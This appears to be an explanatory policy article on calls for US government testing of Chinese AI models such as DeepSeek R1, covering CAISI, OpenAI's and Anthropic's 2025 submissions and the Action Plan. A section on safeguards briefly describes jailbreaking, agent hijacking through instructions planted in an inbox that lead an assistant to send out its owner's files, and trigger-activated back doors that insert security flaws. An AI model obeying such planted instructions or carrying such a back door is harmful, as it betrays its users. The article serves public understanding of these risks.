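# Developer calls for government testing of Chinese AI models

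## What are government AI testing institutes, and why did Chinese models become their concern?

Government AI testing institutes are public bodies that measure what advanced AI models can do, where they fail and how easily people can misuse them. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its British counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), previously the AI Safety Institute. In their early years both worked with American developers such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a little-known company from Hangzhou, released a model that came close to the American ones and that anyone could download. Two months later OpenAI asked the US government to compare American AI with that of rivals and to check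 foreign models for hidden dangers. CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025.

### Testing without the power to forbid

The models at issue are large language models, which are programs that produce text by predicting likely next words from patterns in vast amounts of training text. Nobody can tell from the program alone what a model will do, so testers have to try it out. They give it tasks with known answers and count how many it gets right, or make requests it should refuse and count how often it complies. Developers publish such scores for their own products. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford brief on Chinese AI, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) advise caution with these scores and point out that CAISI found many leading models performed differently in independent tests than their developers had reported.

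CAISI concentrates on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, which its web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists as "demonstrable risks". It does some of its testing of American models before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to such early access in May 2026, and that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often hand over a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure how much the model could reveal about a subject it would otherwise refuse to discuss, such as a pathogen.

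Testing is voluntary, and CAISI cannot license a model, delay its release or ban it. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, compares it with the federal road safety agency, which crash-tests cars, publishes the results and then sets national standards. CAISI can test models but cannot set such standards. President Trump kept testing voluntary in an executive order signed on 2 June 2026, which asks developers to submit their most advanced models for tests of hacking ability before release. The order, quoted in UPI's *Trump signs voluntary executive order on artificial intelligence*, rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) also reads it as encouraging early access without requiring it. The White House finished the testing framework by August, and Stanciuc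 (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported that participation was still voluntary.

UK AISI also depends on developers' goodwill. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the two companies might not give the institute their newest systems. For Anthropic, this would be the second such refusal within a month. When anyone can download a Chinese model, a testing institute can run whatever tests it likes without the developer's agreement, but it has to wait for the release.

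### From the US AI Safety Institute to CAISI

CAISI started under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. Leading AI companies had promised at the time to share details of their models with it and to follow the administration's guidelines on testing. Howard Lutnick, Trump's Commerce Secretary, announced its transformation and new name on 3 June 2025, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). The unit stayed inside NIST, which described it as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research (NIST, 2025). Its new name dropped the word "safety", and it gained a written mandate to assess foreign models.

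The name changed again in 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is the term Trump ordered federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence". *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) describes the effects of that change at NASA. The published evaluations of Chinese models carry the older name, CAISI.

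The US testing agency is small for its task, with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In November 2026, ABC News reported that it lacked a permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the agency's senior officials were to move to the White House. Critics of closer White House control fear political interference with the agency's findings, while others expect it to bring the agency more prominence and perhaps more money.

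### DeepSeek's release of January 2025

DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, and seems to have had little or no direct state support before its success. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering. R1 did particularly well in mathematics. That April, Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek's models performed comparably to the leading American ones and had taken significantly fewer resources to build. Stoyanovich (2025, *Testimony of Dr. Julia Stoyanovich*) attributed part of the saving to a design called mixture of experts. The underlying model has 671 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, but a routing mechanism activates only 37 billion of them for each piece of text, so the model does roughly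 an eighteenth of the arithmetic that its full size would suggest.

DeepSeek made R1's weights (its parameters) free for anyone to download. It released them under the MIT License, which lets people use, alter and redistribute them, including for commercial purposes. The licence for V3, released a month earlier, had restricted redistribution and large-scale commercial use. Meinhardt and colleagues think the two models attracted users because they were free to adapt, fairly cheap to run and good enough for many purposes, and doubt that raw ability was the reason.

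The reaction was greater than that description would suggest. DeepSeek's chat app reached the top of Apple's US app store, and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, suffered the largest one-day loss in value of any company in US stock market history. Investors had assumed that better AI would need ever more of the best chips, and DeepSeek claimed to have built its model without them. Washington also had reason for alarm, because it had restricted exports of the most powerful chips to China since October 2022. By April, Stoyanovich told the subcommittee, "modern-day Sputnik moment" was already a cliché.

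Restrictions followed within weeks. Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea blocked DeepSeek's app or barred it from government devices because of how it handled data, according to *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, an opinion piece from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. NASA and the US Navy told their staff not to use DeepSeek. These governments and agencies acted on their own, months before CAISI published anything on the subject.

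### The app, the API and the downloaded weights

"Using DeepSeek" can mean several things, and they carry different risks.

| Way of using the model | Where the user's data goes | Who can change the model |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's app or website | DeepSeek's servers | DeepSeek |
| DeepSeek's API | DeepSeek's servers, by way of another firm's software | DeepSeek |
| Weights run by an American host | The host's servers | The host, and the customer where the host allows it |
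| Weights run on one's own machine | Nowhere, unless the user connects the model to other services | The user |

Someone who types a question into the app sends it to DeepSeek. Under the company's privacy policy, the data is stored in China under Chinese law, which, CSIS stresses, obliges firms to cooperate with the intelligence services. An API (application programming interface) lets other software send requests to the developer's computers and get answers back. A shop could build a customer service assistant on DeepSeek's API, and its customers might never learn that their messages went to DeepSeek. With both the app and the API, DeepSeek controls the model and can switch to a new version or tighten a filter at any time, so a test result from March may no longer apply in June.

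Downloading the model reverses this, because the user has a fixed copy that DeepSeek can't monitor, change or recall, and the user's questions stay on their machine. The user can also retrain the copy, for example to improve its Portuguese or remove its refusals. Few people can run the full R1 at home, since a model that large needs very powerful computers. DeepSeek therefore also released smaller models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, which it had trained to imitate R1's reasoning.

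Most businesses that want the full model rent it from a host. By April 2025, Microsoft was offering R1 and V3 on its Azure cloud service. Questions sent through Azure go to Microsoft under Microsoft's terms, and DeepSeek does not receive them. The host chooses which version to run and can add its own filters.

Moving a model's weights to another country does not remove what training has put into them. If a model gives slanted answers on Taiwan or readily helps criminals, a copy in Virginia will do the same until somebody retrains it. The objection about data storage applies to the app and the API, while objections about weak refusals, political slant or hidden behaviour also apply to the weights, wherever they run. Early critics often confused the app with the model. CSIS, for example, warned that anyone can download and modify DeepSeek's "application", when what people modify is the model,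 and recommended a ban under the law that Congress had passed against TikTok. Such a ban suits an app, but it is much harder to see how it would reach files that people have already copied.

### Moonshot, Z.ai and the spread of open weights

By the end of 2025, DeepSeek was one of more than a dozen Chinese organisations releasing capable open-weight models. CAISI later tested models from two of the others, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Moonshot AI, a start-up backed by the Chinese technology groups Alibaba and Tencent, makes the Kimi models. Its Kimi K2, released in July 2025, has a trillion parameters and specialises in writing code and operating other software. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, makes the GLM models. It came out of Tsinghua University in Beijing, and its investors include state bodies. It released GLM-4.5 in July 2025 and GLM-5.2 in June 2026.

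American officials had reason to take these models seriously. Between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, against 15.8 per cent for American developers. In December 2025, 22 Chinese open-weight models ranked above the best American one on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers and vote for the better one. Both measures are rough, because developers can game the voting and a download counts the same whether the copy sits idle or serves a million customers. Meinhardt and colleagues concede that no central source has complete data, but they report that American companies, from large technology firms to fashionable start-ups, were widely adopting Chinese models.

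### Safeguards, and ways around them

Developers protect their models in two places. Model-level safeguards are refusals trained into the model itself, such as declining to explain how to make nerve gas. In a common training method, human reviewers rank several answers to the same request, and the developer trains the model to favour the kind the reviewers prefer. According to Stoyanovich, DeepSeek used a lighter procedure for V3, with prepared examples and automatic filtering in place of large-scale human ranking. That alone does not prove V3's refusals are weaker, but it is a reason to test them.

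System-level safeguards are the filters and monitors that a provider runs around a model, such as a program that suspends an account after repeated requests for malicious code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google monitor their APIs this way. Someone who downloads a model's weights does not get these safeguards with them, so a fair comparison has to state whether each model was tested with or without its provider's safeguards.

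In jailbreaking, a user words a request so that a model answers what it was trained to refuse. For example, a fraudster might rephrase a rejected request for a scam email until the model writes it. Agent hijacking is an attack on the user. An AI agent is a model that acts through other software, such as by reading mail or running programs, and a hijacker hides instructions in material the agent will read. An assistant asked to summarise its owner's inbox might follow instructions in a planted message and send the owner's files to a stranger.

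A back door is hidden behaviour that somebody plants in a model and that appears only when a particular trigger is present. For example, a coding model might write sound programs but add a security flaw whenever a request names a certain government department. Back doors are hard to test for because the model behaves normally without the trigger, so testers may find nothing simply because they never tried the right words.

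## What did OpenAI and other developers ask for?

On 23 January 2025, three days after DeepSeek released R1, President Trump ordered officials to draw up an AI Action Plan to keep the United States dominant in AI. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy took public suggestions for the plan from 6 February to 15 March, and developers made their requests in response. The official collection, NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*, holds 10,068 replies. Developers knew they were writing to an administration wary of regulation. The plan was meant to spare companies "unnecessarily burdensome requirements", and Vice President Vance had told a summit in Paris that February that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future.

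### OpenAI's "front door"

Chris Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, signed the company's 15-page submission on 13 March. Its five chapters cover state laws, export controls, copyright, infrastructure and government use of AI. The request for the government to test foreign models is in the chapter on state laws, under the heading "Preemption". Preemption means that federal law overrides state law, and OpenAI's main aim in the chapter was to free American developers from AI rules that individual states were writing.

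Lehane proposed a voluntary partnership between AI companies and the federal government. The Commerce Department would oversee it, "perhaps by reimagining the US AI Safety Institute", and companies would gain a single "front door" to all the agencies concerned with national security and economic competitiveness. The government would use the partnership to:

- learn about risks and useful capabilities from companies that chose to take part, partly by testing models on secure federal premises;
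- compare American AI with that of "competitors and adversaries", which included "evaluating foreign models for the potential for back doors or malign influence";
- coordinate technical standards for testing and safeguarding the most advanced models;
- give American companies tools and classified intelligence on threats such as Chinese economic espionage;
- reward companies for taking part, with easier routes to government contracts and protection for the information they shared;
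- make sure that state laws did not erode America's lead, and shield participating companies from liability.

The passage on foreign models combines two different jobs. The first is comparing American AI with Chinese AI, which testers do by giving both the same tasks and counting the successes. The result shows which is more capable, but not whether either is safe. The second is searching for back doors, which is a security inspection and much harder. Lehane didn't define "malign influence", which could mean propaganda in a model's answers or a foreign government's hold over the company that made it. He also didn't propose a method or say what should happen to a model that failed.

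Lehane's proposal would also treat American and foreign developers differently. An American company could choose whether to take part, and the government would protect its information if it did. Lehane offered foreign developers no such choice. Open weights explain some of this difference, but the government could examine a Chinese open-weight model without its developer's consent, and an OpenAI model only if OpenAI agreed.

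Lehane put the comparison first when he explained the idea to the press. Fox Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan* described an institute refocused on national security and competitiveness. Companies would make their capabilities available to it so that the country could see how it compared with others. Meyer (2025), in *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules*, reported that the Trump administration had gutted the institute through mass firings. OpenAI was therefore offering the administration a reason to keep a body that President Biden had created.

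### The case against DeepSeek

Lehane rated R1 "at best on par with several US models", but thought it mattered as a sign that America's lead was narrow and shrinking. He then made several accusations against DeepSeek, only some of which model testing could settle.

Lehane began by comparing DeepSeek to Huawei, the Chinese maker of telephone network equipment that the US government had spent years trying to keep out of Western networks. Building on DeepSeek's models in critical infrastructure was risky, he wrote, because the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) could compel the company to manipulate them. He did not allege that this had happened, but the claim has some basis in China's intelligence law. The comparison fits DeepSeek's API better than its downloadable weights, because API customers have an ongoing dependence on DeepSeek, much as network operators depend on Huawei for software updates.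 With downloaded weights, any manipulation would have to be in the file already, where a tester has at least a chance of finding it.

Lehane also called DeepSeek "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled", without giving evidence for either claim. The Internet Governance Project (2025), a group of scholars who study internet policy, replied that DeepSeek was not subsidised and that the state did not control its use. TechRadar's *OpenAI calls on US government to ban DeepSeek* found no direct evidence of government control over the company, but noted that its chatbot would not discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. That refusal shows that DeepSeek follows Chinese censorship, but not that the state runs the company. Testing a model also cannot establish who finances its developer, so investigators would have to look at the company's ownership and accounts.

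On privacy, Lehane argued that Chinese law requires DeepSeek to hand over user data on demand, and that the company uses that data to train better systems "for the CCP's use". The Internet Governance Project replied that no major data breach or compromise of American national security attributed to China had ever relied on Chinese-owned apps or equipment. If correct, that is a good reason to doubt the scale of the danger, though it does not rule out a future breach. Lehane's concern applies only to DeepSeek's app and API, and the useful evidence is again outside the model, in the company's privacy policy and in where its software sends data.

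Finally, Lehane wrote that DeepSeek's models "more willingly generate how-to's" for crimes such as identity fraud and intellectual property theft, and linked to a study by the network company Cisco. A tester can check this by making such requests and counting how many the model answers. Lehane also treated the weak refusals as a reflection of the CCP's attitude to American intellectual property. That does not follow, because a developer that had rushed its safety training, or spent little on it, would produce the same result without any guidance from Beijing. Oddly, the passage on testing foreign models mentions back doors and malign influence but not harmful instructions, the charge for which OpenAI had a published study to cite.

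### What American developers would get

Under OpenAI's plan, the benefits for companies that volunteered for federal testing included protection from compulsory state rules on much the same subject. State legislatures had introduced 781 AI bills that year, by the submission's count, and Lehane argued that they favoured China because states could enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. Meyer thought the industry was right to fear conflicting state rules. Lehane proposed protection from state rules on "frontier model security" and gave California's SB 1047 as an example. That bill, which the state's governor had vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety plans. Lehane acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress could override state laws.

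Meyer saw "no small degree of chutzpah" in the idea that Washington should also reward companies for taking part by making it easier for them to win contracts, including for national security work. In the chapter on government use, Lehane asked for faster approval of AI tools that run over the internet, a process that took 12 to 18 months. He suggested criteria for a quicker route, among them that the company be incorporated in the United States and have its own model in the top 20 of a recognised ranking. OpenAI would easily meet both, but a developer incorporated only in China would fail the first, however well its model did in a security test.

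OpenAI wanted a larger market abroad. President Biden's AI diffusion rule, issued in his last days in office, sorted countries into tiers and limited how many advanced American chips all but 18 close allies could import. Lehane proposed to keep the tiers but admit many more countries to the top one if they committed to "democratic AI principles". He also proposed to abolish the limits on computing power for each country. China and its close partners would stay in the bottom tier, without access to American AI. The aim in top-tier countries was to "maximally expand democratic AI systems' market share". Lehane told Fox Business that America was at a moment like 1944, when it built the world's financial system on the dollar.

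OpenAI also used DeepSeek to argue for looser copyright rules. If Chinese developers could train on any data and American ones could not, Lehane wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over". Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, a column in a technology newsletter, called this absurd. It accused both OpenAI and Meta of using DeepSeek to justify policies they had lobbied for before DeepSeek became widely known. The columnist disclosed that his boyfriend worked at Anthropic, but the criticism does not depend on that, because the submission itself cites China to justify one request after another.

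The Internet Governance Project called the whole programme neo-mercantilist, meaning that it joined trade policy to state power to build up a national champion. Its scholars pointed out that OpenAI praised free markets while asking the government to exclude a competitor. This criticism fairly describes the programme, but it is a weaker objection to the testing request alone, which the government could grant without overriding state laws or opening export markets. It would be useful to know whether a model contains a back door, even though the rival asking for the test may have a commercial motive.

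### The ban in another chapter

OpenAI did ask for a ban, but in the chapter on export controls and for a narrower purpose than most readers supposed. Lehane listed security requirements that the United States "could" attach to data centres in Tier I countries to protect the American technology inside them. One was a ban on equipment made in the People's Republic of China (PRC), such as Huawei's AI chips, and on models "that violate user privacy and create security risks".

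The wording allows two readings. On the broad reading, every Chinese model violates privacy and creates risks, so Tier I data centres should run none of them. On the narrow reading, the ban covers only the Chinese models that do these things, and someone has to identify them. The front door could have done this, but Lehane never suggested banning models that failed the government's tests or allowing those that passed.

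Asking the government to test Chinese models does not commit it to banning them, and the results might embarrass the company that asked. Tests could find no back door in a Chinese model, or show that it is better than its American rivals. A ban, on the broad reading, would need no test results because it would depend only on the developer's nationality.

Press reports largely lost this distinction. TechRadar wrote that OpenAI wanted the government to ban DeepSeek in "governments, military, and intelligence services", which the submission does not demand. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI calls on Trump to eliminate restrictions on the AI industry* (2025) reported a request to consider banning Chinese models, but mistakenly included China in "Tier 1", a term for America's friends. Neither article mentioned the proposal to test foreign models. The Internet Governance Project quoted the ban more accurately,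 as one on the use of Chinese models in Tier 1 countries, but it opened by saying that OpenAI was urging Washington to ban its Chinese competitor. It also repeated a comment that the plan resembled China's Great Firewall because it would stop Americans from running foreign code on their own computers. Lehane had asked for rules on data centres and had not proposed controls on what people download at home.

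Lehane also did not specify whether "models" meant DeepSeek's API, its open weights or both. A ban on the API would stop a company in a Tier I country from sending customers' questions to servers in China, while a ban on the weights would stop Microsoft, for example, from running R1 in a German data centre. "Models" seems more likely to mean the weights, since the proposal is about what data centres may use, but the stated reason, the violation of users' privacy, fits only the API. The Internet Governance Project similarly complained that OpenAI confused a model which users can download and modify with an app based in China.

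### Anthropic: test foreign and domestic models alike

Anthropic (2025) sent its submission on 6 March, a week before OpenAI. Anthropic asked the government to develop the ability to "rapidly assess any powerful AI system, foreign or domestic", for uses and misuses relevant to national security. Its main concerns were biological weapons and hacking. A model can be dangerous in those fields without a back door or a foreign government behind it, so Anthropic had less reason than OpenAI to treat Chinese models as a separate class.

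Anthropic's main example was DeepSeek's R1. Anthropic had tested the model and reported that it answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the wording made a malicious purpose obvious. In the same passage, Anthropic conceded that DeepSeek did not yet have capabilities that directly threatened national security. R1 had weak safeguards, but by Anthropic's account it lacked the expertise to be a serious danger. The worry was that a developer in any country would release a later model that had both weak safeguards and real expertise, and that no government could recall it once people had downloaded it.

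Anthropic did not publish the questions, how many it asked, or other models' results on the same test. Readers had to trust a competitor's account, which is an argument for having a public body do the testing.

Anthropic raised the same concern about its own newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which showed "concerning improvements" in its ability to support parts of biological weapons development. The company had checked this finding in voluntary exercises with the American and British institutes. Lehane's submission contains no comparable admission about an OpenAI model. Anthropic also wrote that if evidence showed that AI systems posed critical risks to national security, the law should require "developers like Anthropic" to test for them.

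Anthropic asked the government to keep the AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department and to build on the agreements the institute had signed with American developers. It wanted NIST, together with the intelligence agencies and the Defense Department, to write national security tests and a procedure for applying them systematically. It also asked for secure computers to run the tests on and staff who understood both AI and national security. None of these requests depended on relief from state laws or protection from liability.

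Anthropic had commercial interests in China policy too. It asked for tighter controls on computer chips, which would hold back Chinese developers regardless of how their models tested. It wanted the government to stop sales to China of the H20 chip, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the existing limits. It also wanted to lower the limit on advanced chips that buyers in middle-tier countries could order without review, which was then about $40 million worth. OpenAI, by contrast, wanted fewer limits on sales to friendly countries. But Anthropic's security proposals did not include a ban on Chinese models.

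### Google, Meta, Microsoft and the rest

Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), sent on the same day as OpenAI's submission, mentions China only in a passage about patents. Google did not ask anyone to test Chinese models. It agreed that the government should be able to evaluate advanced models in areas where it had special expertise, such as cybersecurity and nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and it wanted NIST to create voluntary tests. Like OpenAI, it asked for federal law to override state rules on the most advanced models.

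On testing, Google mainly proposed an international norm of "home government" testing. A developer would work with its own government on a narrow set of assessments, and other countries would accept the results, so the developer could "test once, run everywhere". Google would test its models with the US government and would not have to repeat the tests for countries such as the UK or Japan. The same norm would leave the testing of DeepSeek's models to the Chinese government. Google presumably did not intend that, since it spoke of agreements among "aligned countries", but it did not specify who should test models from countries outside that group.

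The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members were then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, addressed the subject in one sentence of its *FMF Response* (2025). The forum wanted the government to keep supporting voluntary tests before and after release, and added that more testing capacity would increase awareness of "how foreign models could be leveraged". It did not ask for an inspection of any particular developer or propose any consequence for a bad result.

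Meta drew almost the opposite conclusion from DeepSeek's success. It gave away the weights of its Llama models and feared that the government would restrict such releases. According to Platformer, it argued that export controls on open models would let Chinese companies like DeepSeek set the standard on which the rest of the world builds. This implied that the US should respond to Chinese open models by releasing more of its own. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* summarised several companies' submissions and listed no request from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon or the French developer Mistral to test foreign models. Microsoft had a reason not to call for a ban, because it was offering R1 to its cloud customers by that April.

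Some organisations that don't sell AI models wanted the same tests as OpenAI and Anthropic. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2025) urged the White House to strengthen the AI Safety Institute, noting that it could evaluate foreign models. The think tank IFP asked the government to build the capacity to evaluate "US and adversary models". Another think tank, the Center for a New American Security, proposed that Americans quickly release altered versions of Chinese open models with the hidden censorship removed, according to a comparison of the submissions in Just Security, an online law and policy journal. Support from such groups makes it harder to dismiss government testing of Chinese models as a scheme by OpenAI to hurt a rival, even if OpenAI also hoped to gain by it.

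### Requests after March 2025

Anthropic repeated its request a few months later, after the institute had become CAISI. In written answers following a House hearing on 25 June 2025, Anthropic (2025) asked Congress to authorise CAISI permanently, so that a later administration could not simply close it. It again asked for tests of "both domestic and foreign AI systems", and argued that they would give policymakers evidence and help the United States lead international discussions on standards. Representative Haley Stevens of Michigan began one of her written questions with Anthropic's testimony about R1 and biological weapons.

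In September 2026, OpenAI called on Washington to use CAISI and work with other countries on "global technical standards for frontier AI", according to ChinaTechNews' *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* (2026), which relayed the news from the technology site Gizmodo. The standards would cover recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. The appeal came at the start of a week of talks between American and Chinese officials on AI safety. It differed from asking Washington to search an adversary's models for back doors, because a common standard would define what every developer should measure and would work only if the Chinese accepted it too.

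| Who asked, and when | Test | Whose models | Consequence sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | National security risks, chiefly biological weapons and hacking | Any powerful model, foreign or domestic | Early warning for the government; compulsory testing if the evidence justified it |
| Lehane for OpenAI, March 2025 | Comparison with American AI; back doors and malign influence | Foreign models, and American ones whose developers agreed | None tied to results; relief from state laws and liability for American participants. The ban on Chinese models in Tier I data centres was a separate request |
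| Google, March 2025 | Voluntary tests for national security risks | Advanced models, each tested by its home government | Access to other countries' markets without further tests |
| Frontier Model Forum, March 2025 | Voluntary tests before and after release | Advanced models in general | More awareness of how others could use foreign models |
| Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, March 2025 | No test of foreign models in the summary by PYMNTS | – | – |
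| Anthropic, after the June 2025 hearing | National security capabilities | Foreign and domestic models | A permanent legal basis for CAISI; evidence for policy and standards |
| OpenAI, September 2026, as reported by ChinaTechNews | Global technical standards, including for self-improving AI | Advanced AI in general | American leadership in setting the standards |

OpenAI continued to warn against Chinese models and began taking the warning directly to customers. At a conference in Dublin on 14 October 2026, its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told businesses using Chinese models to think about safety and security, and recommended Western models "on the cyber front". Global Times' *OpenAI CFO’s claim of cybersecurity risks about Chinese AI models* (2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, quoted an unnamed Chinese expert who attributed the remarks to competition from cheaper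 Chinese models. The newspaper has an interest in defending China's side, but the expert also made the sound point that a developer's nationality does not determine whether its model is secure, and that businesses should also consider where the model runs, what data it can reach and who has access to it.

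## Did the government adopt the developers' request?

The government adopted almost all of the request to test foreign models, but gave OpenAI little of what it had wanted in return. The Commerce Department listed CAISI's duties when it created the centre on 3 June 2025, and the White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July. Both documents use language close to OpenAI's. The similarity does not show that OpenAI caused the policy, since the institute had apparently tested DeepSeek's R1 several weeks before OpenAI wrote to the White House.

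### CAISI's mission statement

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the new centre, CAISI, as a break with regulation. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that officials had for too long pursued censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The department listed six duties for the centre, two of which concern foreign AI. CAISI would assess the capabilities of "U.S. and adversary AI systems", the adoption of foreign systems and "the state of international AI competition". It would also look for security vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, including back doors and "other covert, malicious behavior".

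The department did not define "adversary" or mention China. It also used "foreign" and "adversary" to set different scopes. A study of foreign adoption could include a French model such as Mistral's, but the search for back doors covers only adversaries.

The other duties are domestic or diplomatic. CAISI would help write security guidelines and voluntary standards, sign testing agreements with developers, and work with the intelligence agencies and the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security. It would also represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. CAISI would therefore both advocate for American AI and test it. Its measurements can still be accurate, but a foreign government reading its comparison of American and Chinese models has good reason to ask how it chose the tests.

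### The Action Plan on Chinese models

Seven weeks later, the White House gave CAISI the same tasks as the Commerce Department had, almost word for word. They appear near the end of AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI policy that contains the plan's full text. The White House added that it was concerned about the use of adversaries' AI "in critical infrastructure and elsewhere in the American economy", and told CAISI to work with national security agencies.

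The White House also made the comparison of capabilities part of the security evaluation, whereas Lutnick's department had listed that comparison and the search for back doors as separate duties. A finding that DeepSeek's models are weaker or less popular would therefore belong in the same report as a finding that they are easier to attack.

In the Plan's chapter on free speech, the White House also told CAISI to study Chinese models "for alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship", and to publish the evaluations "as appropriate". Neither OpenAI nor the Commerce Department had mentioned talking points, although propaganda could count as malign influence. The neighbouring clauses suggest that the idea came from the administration's own politics. There the White House told NIST, which includes CAISI, to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change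 from its guidance on AI risk, and told agencies to buy only from developers whose models were free from "ideological bias".

The White House also enlisted CAISI, alongside the intelligence agencies and the Energy Department, to gather and share intelligence on advanced foreign AI projects. This work goes beyond testing models that anyone can download.

| Subject | Lehane for OpenAI, March 2025 | Department of Commerce, June 2025 | Action Plan, July 2025 |
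|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with rivals | American AI against that of "competitors and adversaries" | "U.S. and adversary AI systems" | Same words as Commerce |
| Hidden behaviour | "Back doors" | "Backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" | "Backdoors and other malicious behavior" |
| Influence | "Malign influence" | "Malign foreign influence" | "Malign foreign influence" |
| Adoption of foreign AI | Not requested | Included | Included |
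| State of international competition | Only the comparison of technology | Included | Included |
| Agreement with Communist Party talking points | Not requested | Not included | Included |
| Relief from state laws and liability | Requested | Not included | No liability protection; less federal AI money for states with burdensome AI rules |

OpenAI got much less on state regulation. The White House wanted to keep federal AI money away from states with burdensome rules, but said the federal government should not interfere with states' right to pass "prudent laws". It also did not adopt the ban on Chinese models in allied countries' data centres. In the closest clause, the White House wanted to keep adversaries' software and hardware out of US infrastructure.

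Anthropic, which had wanted foreign and domestic models tested alike, fared better. The White House's reason for testing American models was in line with Anthropic's views. It said that because America leads, the risks in its models are a preview of what adversaries will soon have. It told CAISI to evaluate advanced models for cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers". But such partnerships suit American companies, and the clause on adversaries' models does not mention biological weapons, which had been Anthropic's main worry about R1.

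### The unpublished test of January 2025

The institute did not need a new mandate to test a Chinese model. Remler, who led AI diplomacy at the State Department, recalls in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that he saw it test R1 within a week of the model's release, so by 27 January 2025, more than six weeks before OpenAI's submission. The results then stayed inside the government for months, which Remler blames on indecision among the Commerce Department's leaders. R1 had come out on the day of President Trump's inauguration, so the institute was reporting to an administration that had just taken office and had not decided whether to keep the institute.

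This seems to be the only published account of the test. Remler was in a position to know, but he does not give scores, name the tests or cite a document, and he uses the account to argue for faster publication. His report for the Center for a New American Security, *Red Lines* (2026), describes similar delays with later evaluations, but it is not independent confirmation because he wrote it too. The first official results for R1 came out on 30 September 2025, in CAISI's evaluation of three DeepSeek models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* attributes that evaluation to the Action Plan and does not mention an earlier test.

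If Remler is right, OpenAI asked for something the institute had already done privately at least once. The comparison with American models and the public report still came after OpenAI's request, but nobody outside the government can tell how much of the work the institute had finished by January.

### How much influence did OpenAI have?

The case for OpenAI's influence rests on timing and on how closely the proposal as a whole resembles CAISI's role. Lutnick acted less than twelve weeks after Lehane sent the submission. Besides the overlaps in the table, the department's description of CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact" closely matches Lehane's idea that the old institute might become a "front door". In his chapter on exports, Lehane also asked officials to keep representing American companies in international standards bodies, which resembles another of CAISI's duties. So many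 matches are hard to attribute to chance. The lack of credit to OpenAI from the White House is weak evidence against its influence, because the submission carried a standard notice allowing the government to reuse its contents without attribution.

The White House took the Action Plan's wording from the Commerce Department, so the plan's resemblance to OpenAI's text adds little independent evidence that the government adopted the developers' request.

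The individual phrases are also weaker evidence than the overall shape. American officials had worried for years about back doors in Huawei's equipment, and the intelligence agencies had opened a Foreign Malign Influence Center in 2022. The phrase "U.S. and adversary AI systems" is closer to the think tank IFP's "US and adversary models" than to anything in OpenAI's submission. In testimony to the House Science Committee that spring, IFP's Tim Fist also proposed that the Commerce Secretary or the National Security Council have NIST set up or adapt a national security team, perhaps within the AI Safety Institute.

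Defenders of the administration could point out that it received a lot of other advice. *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a House Science Committee hearing briefing, describes the Plan as incorporating the more than 10,000 public comments. The number alone proves little, since few commenters are likely to have raised back doors in language models. Anthropic's submission is better evidence, because Anthropic asked for tests of foreign models a week before OpenAI did.

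Congress had its own interest in the subject. In 2024, before R1 existed, the House Science Committee approved a bill to authorise a centre much like CAISI. In February 2025, House members introduced the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported that one of the bill's sponsors, Darin LaHood, later hoped CAISI's findings would win it more support. The bill shows that lawmakers were already worried about DeepSeek, but it proposed banning DeepSeek from government devices rather than setting up a programme of tests.

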